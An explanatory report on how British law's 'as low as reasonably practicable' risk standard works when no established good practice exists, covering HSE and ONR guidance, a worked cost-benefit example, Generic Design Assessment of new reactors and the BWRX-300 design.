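# Showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable when a technology has no established good practice

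## The duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, and what good practice does in it

British law requires anyone whose work puts people at risk to make that risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which safety engineers shorten to ALARP. The same standard applies to a bakery and a nuclear power station. A company has to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would far outweigh the safety it adds. The risk does not have to fall to zero, and for most kinds of work the standard has no list of compulsory precautions.

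Few companies work out from scratch whether their risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Most follow the established good practice of their industry, and the regulator normally accepts that as enough. Where there is no established good practice, as may be the case for a new type of reactor or a pipeline for captured carbon dioxide, the company must show by some other means that the risk is low enough. British regulators have handled several such cases. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may now be in a similar position, which raises the question of whether the methods used for reactors and pipelines would work for them.

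### The legal duty

The duty comes from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Under section 2, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends the duty to people outside the firm whom its business may affect, such as the neighbours of a chemical works. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, treats the statutory phrase and ALARP as interchangeable in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff. Regulators use "dutyholder" for whoever carries the duty, and HSE defines the dutyholder as the person or organisation that creates the risk.

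The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

The gross disproportion test can require a dutyholder to pay for a measure whose costs exceed its benefits, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Most real decisions fall between these extremes, and HSE concedes that no simple formula settles them.

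HSE's hazardous installations directorate once gave inspectors working figures for gross disproportion in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE has since withdrawn. The directorate divided the cost of a measure, per death prevented, by the value that government economists put on preventing one death. Where the risk was already close to trivial, this ratio had to reach at least 1, and possibly 2, before a dutyholder could call the cost grossly disproportionate. Where the risk was close to intolerable, it had to reach at least 10. The companion *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and also withdrawn, put the value of preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, a measure that costs £8 million and would on average prevent one death has a ratio of nearly 5. An operator whose risk was close to intolerable would have to pay for it,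 while one whose risk was close to trivial would have a fair case for refusing.

A firm's finances are not part of the weighing. According to its guidance on ALARP, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over the nuclear part of HSE's work, does not consider whether a dutyholder can afford a measure and holds large and small firms to the same standard. Under section 40 of the Act, a dutyholder who is prosecuted must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

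Critics object to the word "gross", which does not appear in the statutory duty. In *Baker v Quantum*, a case about the phrase "reasonably practicable" in the older Factories Act 1961, a judge called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording. The law firm Burges Salmon recalled that remark when a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed, in November 2025, to ask simply what is proportionate. The government preferred to define the term, and in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) it undertook to consult on a statutory definition of "grossly disproportionate" and to finalise any change before the end of 2026. The 1949 test applies until a definition takes effect. The wider programme has slipped. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that found significant progress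 on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations by late September.

### Three bands of risk

HSE expects a greater disproportion for larger risks, so a dutyholder needs to know roughly how large its risk is. HSE published a scale for this in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended to all industries a framework first written for nuclear power stations in 1988. The scale has three bands, and HSE gave yearly figures for the boundaries between them for risks of death.

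| Band | Yearly risk of death to a worker | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops unless the dutyholder can lower the risk or has exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | The dutyholder assesses the risk, reduces it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
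| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Usually nothing further, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

A "tolerable" risk here is one that society is willing to live with in return for some benefit, provided that somebody is controlling it properly. Not everyone exposed to the risk would necessarily agree to it.

HSE described the figures as guidelines to be used with common sense, and said that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, which is about a twentieth of the limit for workers. The rate in services was about one in 389,000. Both rates fall in the middle band, so a firm proves very little by showing that it is below the upper limit. It must still show that it could not reasonably have done more. HSE may also act when a risk falls in the lowest band. Over five years in the 1990s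 the public's yearly risk of death from using gas averaged about one in 1.5 million, which is broadly acceptable on the scale, but HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk.

Accidents that could kill many people at once have a separate criterion. HSE proposed to treat the risk from a single major industrial activity as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. It based this figure on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to the surrounding population, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE warned that the criterion might not be valid for very different kinds of risk, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

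The 2001 document is now archived while HSE reviews its ALARP guidelines for inspectors. HSE (2025) said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### What counts as good practice

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as those standards of risk control that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a dutyholder applies them appropriately to a relevant case. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of any sensible way of doing a job. HSE decides which standards qualify by seeking consensus among employers, trade associations, unions, government departments, safety professionals and suppliers.

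Approved Codes of Practice carry the most weight of the written sources and have a special status in court. A dutyholder who follows a code has done enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers. If a dutyholder is prosecuted and has not followed the code, it will be found at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE's own guidance ranks next. HSE may also recognise guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as the British Standards Institution or the International Organization for Standardization, and guidance that a trade federation or professional institution has agreed for its sector. Good practice can also be unwritten, if an industry has a well-defined and established way of controlling the hazard.

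HSE recognises any of these as good practice only if the standard takes account of the risk to individuals and society, the costs and benefits, and technical feasibility. The standard should favour removing the hazard, or containing it by engineering, over relying on written procedures and protective equipment. It must also make clear which circumstances it covers.

These tests separate good practice from common practice, which is what most firms do. An industry's habits become good practice only once HSE has examined them and found that they satisfy the law. Best practice usually means a standard above the legal minimum. HSE tells its staff not to enforce a stricter standard just because a few leading firms have adopted it, and it allows those firms to return to the accepted level. A small group of companies therefore cannot create good practice by their own example.

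The nuclear industry usually calls good practice "relevant good practice". Wangmo reported that ONR published a policy on it in 2026, stressing that the term is a regulatory concept with no basis in statute. The government expects nuclear dutyholders to identify the relevant good practice themselves, and to look for it in other high-hazard industries as well as their own.

### The shortcut

Good practice matters so much because a dutyholder who adopts it can rely on the work of the people who agreed the standard. They have already compared the risk with the cost of controlling it, considered what was technically feasible and judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. According to HSE's guidance on hazardous installations, the dutyholder then no longer needs to take explicit account of these things, but the legal duty remains. Principles that the UK government published for the nuclear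 industry in November 2025 likewise describe established good practice as the way to approach the duty in most cases.

Suppose a workshop has a machine whose moving parts could catch a hand. Without good practice, the owner would have to estimate how often someone might touch those parts and how bad the injury would be, then weigh that risk against the price of a guard. An owner who ran the machine for two minutes a week might conclude that the risk was too small to justify the expense. But if good practice is to fit a guard, HSE expects one however briefly the machine runs, and the owner does not need to do the calculation. An owner who prefers another device, such as a light beam that stops the machine when a hand crosses it, must satisfy HSE that the device protects people at least as well.

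The shortcut works only while the good practice is relevant to the hazard, is up to date and covers all of the hazard. Standards change as technology improves, controls become cheaper or people learn more about the hazard. HSE expects new plant to meet current good practice from the start, but the owner of an old plant must upgrade it as far as is reasonably practicable, which may mean upgrading it only partly.

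Operators can rely on good practice alone in fewer cases when the hazard is large. HSE told inspectors of major chemical sites that following codes and standards could be a sufficient demonstration where the risk was broadly acceptable. In the middle band, the operator had to make a case specific to the site, in more depth the closer the risk came to the upper limit. Where a failure could have severe consequences, HSE's policy since 2003 has been to give more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments that failure is improbable.

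### Safety cases and permission to operate

For the most hazardous activities, the dutyholder sets out its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators of the largest chemical sites write a version called a safety report, which describes possible accidents, their likely consequences and the measures against them. HSE reduced the ALARP part of such a report to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

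The UK government complained in 2026 that safety cases in the nuclear industry had become too detailed and served mainly to satisfy the regulator. The taskforce wanted them to be written for dutyholders' own use again, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The people who run a plant may learn very little about what keeps it safe from a safety case that consultants wrote to pass an inspection.

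How much a safety case can achieve also depends on when the regulator has to be satisfied. Most British employers need no approval before they start work. HSE inspects some of them, investigates incidents, serves notices on those who fall short and prosecutes the worst. A firm can therefore run for years on a poor risk assessment before anyone in authority reads it, and the first real test of that assessment may be an accident. A few activities that could do great harm and that worry the public need HSE's consent first. If the evidence is too thin to convince HSE, the activity does not begin, and the dutyholder bears the cost of the delay.

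There are steps between these two arrangements. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE ranked the options from least to most stringent: notifying the regulator of the hazard, drawing up a safety case, and obtaining a licence with specific conditions, as the operator of a nuclear power station must. A dutyholder may therefore have to write a safety case without needing the regulator to accept it before operation starts. HSE regarded regulations of this type as generally a last resort because they take up so many resources.

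### Where good practice runs out

HSE accepts that good practice does not cover every risk. An earlier version of its *Expert guidance on risk management* said that all its ALARP documents were meant for work so unusual that "good practice is not yet established", or for work that carries a risk of disaster. In 2001 HSE expected gaps in good practice where hazards are new or little studied, and where people encounter a hazard in exceptional circumstances. It also allowed that existing good practice might not control a risk adequately. Its guide for new staff names new technology as a case where there may be no relevant good practice, so the dutyholder has to return to first principles and compare the risk directly with the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

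The HSE directorate that dealt with the most dangerous sites told its inspectors that good practice might not exist or might not be relevant for some hazards under safety case regimes, and that elsewhere it might be too narrow to meet the ALARP standard. As an example, it said that most of the guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public.

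## What regulators ask for when no good practice exists

Good practice can be missing in three ways. Perhaps nobody has developed any for the hazard. An industry may have developed it for a different use or scale. Or the practice may suit the activity but cover only some of the possible accidents, as with the onshore guidance that neglected risks to the public. British regulators expect different evidence in each situation, so a dutyholder needs to know which applies before it begins its safety case.

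### Telling the situations apart

To work out which situation applies, a dutyholder asks, in order, three questions drawn from HSE and ONR guidance and stops at the first "no".

| Question | If the answer is no | What the dutyholder has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Does any recognised standard deal with this hazard? | No practice exists | An assessment from first principles and a comparison of options |
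| Did the authors of the standard have similar conditions in mind? | The practice belongs to another use or scale | The standard as a starting point, with an argument for its relevance and for any changes |
| Does the standard cover every foreseeable accident? | The practice covers part of the hazard | Compliance where the standard applies, and a search for further measures where it does not |

ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) states that meeting a standard is often enough if the circumstances are "sufficiently close" to those in which it was developed. ONR does not define how close that is. A higher pressure, a larger quantity of material or a nearby town could each make a familiar standard unsafe to rely on, and the dutyholder has to explain why the standard is still safe to use despite such differences.

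The questions apply to each hazard separately, because one plant can be in all three situations at once. A new chemical works might have tanks and pipes covered by existing standards, store a familiar solvent in ten times the usual quantity, and run a reaction that nobody has tried outside a laboratory. An owner who called the whole works novel would discard useful standards for the tanks and pipes, while calling it all conventional would leave the reaction without close examination.

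HSE gives dutyholders a short sequence to follow for high-hazard plants that good practice does not fully cover. They review their accident scenarios and safety arrangements, identify the relevant good practice, and comply with it as far as it applies. They then consider whether other measures would reduce the risk further, and adopt any that are reasonably practicable. This works well enough when existing practice covers most of the hazard, but dutyholders need a fuller procedure when it covers very little, because nearly all the effort then goes into searching for other measures.

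### The fallback procedure

HSE and ONR describe the fuller procedure across several documents. One of them, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, explains how HSE makes its own decisions. It is not a set of instructions to companies, although HSE acknowledges that some industry bodies use it to inform their own decisions.

If a hazard has no established good practice, HSE first looks at what people do in comparable circumstances and considers whether that practice would apply directly or could be suitably modified. Before accepting a past practice, ONR seeks evidence that it is still relevant and considers whether its users adopted it for safety reasons. For example, the thickness of a wall built to keep out noise is weak evidence of how thick a blast wall should be.

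The strictest standard in another field is not always the right one to borrow. For example, HSE calls it "hardly a realistic proposition" to make furniture manufacturers adopt the technology that keeps medicine factories clinically clean. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, discourages combining parts of several standards where one authoritative standard covers the whole subject, but accepts that a combination may sometimes be warranted.

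Next, the dutyholder works out from first principles what could go wrong, who could be hurt, how likely that is and how bad it would be. ONR expects this assessment to cover all the groups at risk and the whole life of the facility, from construction to decommissioning. It should also cover dangers that the safety measures introduce, for example when a protection system operates at the wrong moment. The assessment normally covers only reasonably foreseeable events, but HSE goes further where the consequences would be extreme. For example, the operator of a major hazard site should consider a severe earthquake, which is very unlikely in Britain but could set off a much larger disaster.

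No one can yet measure the exposure of a new plant's workers or neighbours, so assessors use hypothetical people. For a nuclear site, HSE suggests a child who is always at home in the nearest house, a person who regularly eats as much of the most contaminated local food as is plausible, and someone who stands at the point of highest dose throughout an accident. If the plant is safe enough for these hypothetical people, it should be safe enough for anyone who lives nearby.

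The list of hazards may still be incomplete. HSE calls this ignorance, and distinguishes it from uncertainty, where people know which factors matter but not how likely or severe the harm would be. Its remedies are to involve people from many disciplines and interest groups, and to publish the reasoning early enough for outsiders to challenge it. No calculation can correct for a hazard that nobody has thought of. This seriously limits the procedure when a technology is new, because engineers learned much of what they know about the hazards of older technologies from accidents.

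The dutyholder then lists its options. The nuclear industry calls this "optioneering", and ONR expects more of it where relevant good practice is lacking. The list should begin with the safest option and include partial measures and combinations, and the dutyholder should record why it rejected each option it did not choose. Starting with the safest option rather than the cheapest means that the dutyholder must justify each precaution it removes, instead of each one it adds.

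ONR also ranks types of measure. It prefers measures that remove or reduce the hazard, followed by designs that tolerate faults, and then passive protection, such as a solid barrier, which works without anything having to switch on. Automatic systems rank above those that an operator must start by hand, and measures that only limit the harm after an accident rank last. HSE used the Chernobyl reactor to show why the basic design matters. Under certain conditions, water turning to steam in the core of that type of reactor could speed up the nuclear reaction, which produced more heat and therefore more steam. HSE said it would not license such a design in Great Britain.

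Finally, the dutyholder adopts the safest option, or combination of options, that passes the gross disproportion test. The cost includes buying, installing, running and maintaining the equipment, and any production lost as a direct result. HSE subtracts savings, such as less damage from accidents, and disregards the extra cost of a "deluxe" version where a standard one would work as well. If fitting the equipment extends a power station's shutdown, ONR counts only the additional days. How soon an option can be in place also matters, because a modest improvement that is ready this year may prevent more harm than a better one that takes a decade.

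HSE normally compares each further measure with the dutyholder's present situation or, failing that, with an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. A company with a completely new technology may have neither baseline. HSE suggests that designers of new plant compare their work with the safety levels that other "best practice" designs have achieved, but this helps only if another design does a similar job.

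The procedure does not always need numbers. In 1993 HSE studied the annual fair at Pinner, in north-west London, which brings about 50,000 people and increasingly large rides into the town's narrow central streets. The assessors watched the fair being set up, run and taken down. They compared what they saw with codes of practice and with good practice at comparable events, and heard from residents, the council and the police. They ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The council, the emergency services and the showmen's guild then agreed a series of measures, and HSE found significant improvements when it went back in 1994. However, the assessors could watch the hazard for themselves and everyone involved already knew how crowds behave, neither of which is true of many new technologies.

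When no option is good enough, HSE considers a ban, although it says such cases are relatively rare. One involved 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer and turns easily from solid to vapour, which makes it very hard to protect workers from it. Regulations banned its manufacture and use in 1967.

### Caution when the risk is uncertain

HSE identifies three sources of uncertainty. The first is sparse data, for which analysts can calculate a margin of error and use sensitivity analysis to test how much the answer changes when they vary an assumption. The second is that the mathematical model may be wrong, for example about how fast a crack grows in a pressure vessel. For this, HSE relies mainly on peer review and openness to rival models, and on expert judgement where nobody can test the rivals. The third is that some systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions that nobody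 can predict what they will do.

HSE responds to uncertainty by replacing measurements with cautious assumptions. When analysts know both the likelihood and the consequences of an accident fairly well, they do an ordinary risk assessment and test its assumptions. As the likelihood becomes harder to estimate, they give more weight to the consequences, and in the extreme case they assume that the accident will happen. As the consequences become harder to estimate, they assign plausible ones to the hazard. For instance, HSE might assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and would then require very strict controls. The assumed accident can range from the most likely of the bad cases to the worst possible one, depending on how much is unknown.

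Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventive action. HSE will invoke the principle if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and if the evidence is too uncertain for anyone to evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue the assessment. A sound theory of how the harm would come about is a good reason, as is a resemblance to something already known to be dangerous, but speculation is not. A dutyholder that borrows its safety measures from a dangerous industry may be suggesting such a resemblance, and so giving HSE a reason for caution.

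A clean record is weak evidence of safety when a technology is new. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it accepts that finding nothing after a long and thorough search may be some evidence of safety. For the same degree of uncertainty, it requires stricter measures if the harm would be irreversible or would affect future generations.

ONR's approach to uncertainty relies more on the structure of the safety case. ONR expects several independent arguments of different kinds, so that the case does not depend too heavily on any one of them. It also expects dutyholders to use data and assumptions that err on the side of safety, and to reduce uncertainty through research or better data where reasonably practicable. For security decisions, ONR uses qualitative judgements about threats, vulnerabilities and consequences instead of its risk framework,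 because attackers plan deliberately and engineers cannot estimate the chance of an attack as they can the chance of a pump failure.

ONR also warns that pessimistic assumptions can make a plant less safe. For example, if analysts assumed an accident violent enough to destroy any filter, a filter that would work in most real accidents would appear useless, and the dutyholder would conclude that nothing more was worth doing. ONR therefore accepts that a realistic estimate may lead to a safer result for severe accidents, and recommends one when a short-term increase in risk has to be weighed against a long-term reduction, as in decommissioning. Realistic estimates can miss a point where a small change in conditions makes the consequences much worse, so ONR expects dutyholders to look for such points with sensitivity studies.

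Neither regulator has a formula for how far to lean towards caution.

### A worked example

Suppose an accident at a new plant would kill 50 people. Nobody has operated such a plant before, and the engineers can say only that the accident would happen between once in a million years and once in 10,000 years. A safety measure costing £1 million would remove 90% of the risk for 40 years. The example uses a disproportion factor of 10 and a value of £2 million for preventing one death, a round figure somewhat above the 2008 figure of £1.65 million.

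The expected number of deaths the measure prevents is 50 × 0.9 × 40 × the yearly frequency, or 1,800 times the frequency. The most the dutyholder would have to spend is that expected number of deaths × £2 million × 10.

| Frequency of the accident | Expected deaths prevented in 40 years | Value of preventing them | Most the dutyholder must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million a year | 0.0018 | £3,600 | £36,000 |
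| 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.018 | £36,000 | £360,000 |
| 1 in 36,000 a year | 0.05 | £100,000 | £1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.18 | £360,000 | £3.6 million |

The dutyholder must buy the measure if the accident is expected more often than about once in 36,000 years, and may refuse it otherwise. The engineers' range includes frequencies above and below that threshold, so it doesn't settle whether the dutyholder must buy the measure.

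Whether the measure is required depends on how the range is averaged. If every frequency in it is equally likely, the average is about one in 20,000 a year, the limit is £1.8 million and the measure is required. But engineers usually think about rare events in powers of ten. If the frequency is as likely to be between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, the average falls to about one in 47,000, the limit falls to about £770,000 and the dutyholder may refuse the measure. The evidence gives no reason to prefer one way of averaging over the other.

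The other inputs matter less but are also disputable. The factor of 10 suits only high risks. HSE's withdrawn figures for inspectors used it that way, and ONR cites similar advice that John Locke, a former head of HSE, gave the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. At one in 10,000 a year, the accident is half as frequent as HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people, so a factor of 10 seems right. At one in a million, it is 200 times less frequent than that limit, and a factor of 2 would reduce the £36,000 to £7,200. Economists also give less weight to benefits in the distant future. At the rates HSE used in 2001, the 40 years would count as about 28, and every spending limit in the table would fall by roughly 30%.

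ONR accepts a cost-benefit analysis like this one as support for an argument about what is reasonably practicable, but not as the whole argument or as an excuse for poor engineering. It expects a sensitivity analysis where the inputs are uncertain, and its inspectors consider whether the dutyholder's decision is "robust to uncertainty". A refusal to spend the £1 million would fail that test because it is right at only one end of the range.

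The burden of proof is another reason to fit the measure, because the dutyholder cannot show gross disproportion while the accident may be frequent enough to justify the measure more than three times over. HSE concentrates on consequences when likelihood is uncertain, so it would also focus on the 50 deaths. The dutyholder would probably have to fit the measure unless it found a cheaper one that gave most of the same protection, or produced good evidence that the accident is rarer than once in 36,000 years. Research might supply that evidence, but it would not by itself make the plant safer. HSE similarly says that frequent checks on a critical component help an operator predict when it might fail, but that the chance of failure falls only if someone repairs it.

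Keith Miller, a critic of predictive risk calculations, says that a reasoned argument is legally sounder than such a calculation. The example supports him, since a dutyholder could get whichever answer it wanted by choosing a frequency from within the range. A court would learn more from an account of which measures the dutyholder considered and why it rejected some of them. ONR likewise describes the gross disproportion test as primarily qualitative. Numbers still have a place. The 1949 judgment refers to a "computation", and ONR expects an explicit comparison of costs and benefits when good practice and risk estimates are not enough to make the case. In the example, the most useful result of the arithmetic is the break-even frequency, because it shows exactly what the dutyholder would have to prove.

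### Whether the procedure favours old designs

A procedure that begins with precedent puts inventors at a disadvantage. A new design cannot have decades of operating experience, and committees rarely write codes for machines that do not yet exist. If regulators ask for both operating experience and compliance with a code, an old design with known faults may be easier to approve than a new one that would be safer.

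Some of ONR's policies support this objection. It treats the detailed reference levels that European nuclear regulators wrote for reactors as good practice, but these apply only to existing reactors. Inspectors normally leave an activity alone if its risk is very low, its controls follow good practice and it is not "new, novel, or complex", so a novel activity with an equally low risk is likely to get more scrutiny. ONR also accepts that a reactor already built can serve as the template for the next one, generally without reopening the earlier arguments about risk, as long as the overall risk is low and not too much time has passed.

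Regulators say that the law does not require anyone to follow precedent. According to ONR, a dutyholder may use a different approach if it reduces risk as low as reasonably practicable, and good practice is usually only a starting point in novel circumstances. HSE argues that innovators benefit from a law that sets goals and leaves the methods to them, because they can introduce a new technology without waiting for Parliament to rewrite the rules. It has also run a "regulatory sandbox" for the construction industry, in which regulators and technology companies explored new safety technology together and looked for barriers to its use.

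This is a good answer to the charge that the law forbids new designs, but it is less convincing about cost. The first company to use a technology has to pay for safety evidence that its competitors may later use for free. The extra burden is partly justified, because faults in old designs have had more time to emerge. But a company gains little from regulators' freedom to accept a new kind of argument if it cannot predict which arguments they will accept.

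## New reactor designs and Generic Design Assessment

The designer of a new reactor usually cannot point to an identical plant that has run safely for years. British regulators therefore look at the record of the earlier designs the reactor is based on, and at how well it follows principles that apply to any reactor, such as having several independent barriers against a release of radioactivity. They do this in stages before construction, through Generic Design Assessment (GDA). The assessment is "generic" because the design does not yet need to be for a particular site.

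The regulators developed GDA after the government's energy review of 2006 and began the first assessments in 2007. They wanted to reach designers early, because moving a valve on a drawing costs very little, while moving it in a half-built power station is expensive and may delay the whole project. Timing also affects what the law requires, because a measure that is reasonably practicable at the design stage may be grossly disproportionate once the plant exists.

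### Who takes part

A reactor's vendor normally requests the assessment, according to the *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The vendor applies to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which checks that the request fits government policy and then asks the regulators to start. ONR assesses safety and security, and the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales assess the effects on the environment. The vendor pays ONR's costs, including those of any outside experts ONR hires.

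The vendor must also publish its safety case, apart from commercial and security secrets, and answer comments from the public. The comments may not provide much outside challenge. During the year-long second step for the BWRX-300, a small American reactor, the public sent seven comments, and none directly affected the regulator's assessment, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300 Step 2 Summary Report* (2025).

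The operator that will be legally responsible for the power station's safety may not take part in Generic Design Assessment. ONR encourages operators to take part but cannot require them to, because an assessment may finish before any operator has chosen the design. ONR therefore expects the vendor to write a safety case that an operator could later take over and use.

### The three steps

| Step | ONR's indicative time | What the regulators decide |
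|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | 12 months | What the assessment will cover, which documents the vendor will submit, and how it will close any gaps against British expectations |
| 2. Fundamental assessment | 12 months | Whether anything in the design would rule out building it in Britain |
| 3. Detailed assessment | 24 months | Whether the detailed evidence supports the safety case |

A design moves to the next step only when ONR judges that the design and the vendor are both ready. ONR's inspectors review the main claims broadly and then examine a sample of the evidence, mostly from areas where a weakness would be serious. The vendor, and later the operator, remains responsible for whatever the inspectors do not sample.

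A vendor may stop after Step 2 and receive a written statement of ONR's findings. However, ONR declines to assess a submission that covers too little of the design to judge. For example, it would not assess a new type of control system on its own, because whether such a system is good enough depends on the rest of the reactor.

Regulators raise questions and concerns with the vendor at three levels. A regulatory query is a request for clarification and does not imply that anything is wrong. A regulatory observation identifies a potential shortfall that the vendor must do new work to resolve. A regulatory issue concerns a shortfall serious enough to prevent acceptance of the design. The regulators may turn a poorly answered query into an observation or an issue, and they can raise a serious problem as an issue straight away. For each observation or issue, the vendor must write a resolution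 plan, which the regulators publish. By the end of Step 2 for the BWRX-300, the regulators had raised 181 queries and four observations (three from ONR).

### What a design acceptance permits

If Step 3 goes well, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which means it is confident that the design can be built and operated safely and securely on any site that fits the vendor's assumptions about factors such as earthquakes, extreme weather and the local population. If significant but solvable problems remain, ONR may issue an interim confirmation that lists them, and the vendor must resolve them before ONR will consider allowing nuclear construction. ONR may also refuse to issue any confirmation.

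Some questions have to wait for the operator because the answers depend on the site, the choice of supplier or tests of the finished plant. ONR records the important ones as "assessment findings", which the operator must resolve.

A confirmation has no legal force and does not permit construction. An operator still needs a nuclear site licence, and then ONR's permission to start any construction that matters for nuclear safety. A company can apply for a licence with a design that has never been through GDA. A confirmation benefits the vendor because ONR undertakes not to reassess what it has already accepted unless the design changes or new information emerges. The confirmation lasts ten years. To renew it, the vendor has to review the safety case again and may have to add improvements that have become reasonably practicable since.

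### Arguing ALARP without an operating history

Most designs that enter GDA come from abroad, and their designers may have made the main decisions without knowing about ALARP. *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s technical guidance for inspectors, requires vendors to explain how they made the significant choices and why the result is consistent with ALARP, but not to redo the work. An explanation written years after a decision is weaker evidence than a record made at the time, because the writer already knows which answer to defend. ONR therefore also expects vendors to have a procedure for new design decisions that compares several options openly.

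The comparison with earlier designs is often the most persuasive part of the case. A vendor takes a reactor with a known record, lists what it has changed and argues that each change removes a hazard or makes an accident less likely. This can only show that the new reactor is safer than the old one, and to satisfy ALARP the vendor must also show that no further improvement is reasonably practicable. The old reactor's record is good evidence only for parts that are unchanged and do the same job under the same conditions.

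Defence in depth helps with the parts of a design that have changed. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels of protection, which start with preventing faults and end with limiting the harm from a release. If one level fails, the next should still work. A designer can apply this to equipment that nobody has used before, but must show that the levels are independent. For example, if two pumps depend on the same power cable, a single fault in the cable can stop both.

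ONR also expects vendors to produce a "fault schedule", a table of the events that could start an accident, how often each might happen, how much harm it would do if nothing intervened, and which equipment or human actions would prevent that harm. Engineers then calculate how the plant would respond to these events under deliberately unfavourable assumptions, such as one safety system being out of service. If the reactor stays safe in the calculation, small errors in the engineers' knowledge should not matter much.

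Probabilistic analysis uses more realistic assumptions and combines the frequencies of all the accident sequences. ONR's inspectors compare the results with nine groups of numerical targets, each with an upper level that a new plant should at least meet and a lower level that represents modern standards. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, ONR's Safety Assessment Principles put the upper level at one in 100,000 a year and the lower level at one in 10 million a year. Apart from two limits on radiation doses in normal operation, the targets are not legal requirements. A vendor must make every reasonably practicable improvement even after reaching the lower level, but may stop before reaching it if no further improvement is reasonably practicable. The estimated frequencies are least reliable for new equipment, because it has no failure record and analysts have to use the record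 of something similar.

### The BWRX-300

The BWRX-300 is a boiling water reactor, in which water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam drives the turbine directly. It would generate about 300 megawatts of electricity, roughly a fifth as much as the same company's largest boiling water design. Water circulates naturally through the core in its tall vessel, whereas older plants mostly use pumps. After a shutdown, isolation condensers remove the remaining heat without pumps, by condensing steam in pipes cooled by pools of water. Each of the three condenser loops can remove about 33 megawatts, so if one failed, the other two could still remove between 7% and 8% of the reactor's full heat output. That is roughly what the fuel gives off immediately after shutdown, and the heat then falls quickly.

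GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Preliminary Safety Report (PSR) Chapter 27* (2025) divides the work on ALARP into three phases.

- Phase 1 is a review of the whole plant. Engineers describe how the design evolved, compare it with good practice and operating experience, look for the largest contributors to risk, and list possible shortfalls in order of priority.
- In Phase 2 they generate options for dealing with each shortfall, compare them and decide which to adopt. They may reject an improvement only if its cost is grossly disproportionate.
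- In Phase 3 they look at the whole plant again, to check that no single risk dominates and that no reasonably practicable improvement remains. They then update the design and return to Phase 1.

GE Hitachi planned to complete only Phase 1 during GDA. It would do no detailed work on Phase 2, and for Phase 3 it would provide a statement of confidence and a plan. The comparison of options and the gross disproportion test, which are central to an ALARP argument, would therefore not be done until someone wanted to build the reactor in Britain.

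The review of the design's history is the strongest part of the chapter. The BWRX-300 is the tenth generation of its family, and GE Hitachi cites more than 2,000 reactor-years of experience with the previous nine. The fuel is a standard type, and the company had delivered over 18,000 assemblies of it by 2019. Natural circulation eliminates the large pumps and their pipework, as well as the maintenance on them that would expose workers to radiation.

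The reactor-years provide a good deal of evidence about the fuel and the water chemistry, but much less about how the whole reactor would behave in an accident. Most of the earlier reactors used pumps. The natural-circulation members of the family are a few small plants and two later designs, the SBWR and the ESBWR, which ONR points out have never been built. GE Hitachi has partly filled the gap in accident evidence with full-scale tests of a prototype isolation condenser, which it carried out for the ESBWR.

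Each large pipe has two isolation valves attached directly to the reactor vessel, so the plant can shut off a broken pipe quickly. In the chapter, GE Hitachi wrote that this "removes the potential" for a leak that nobody can isolate. One of ONR's three observations was about that kind of accident, which shows why regulators check such arguments. The other two concerned the diversity of the control systems and how the design provides for dismantling the plant at the end of its life.

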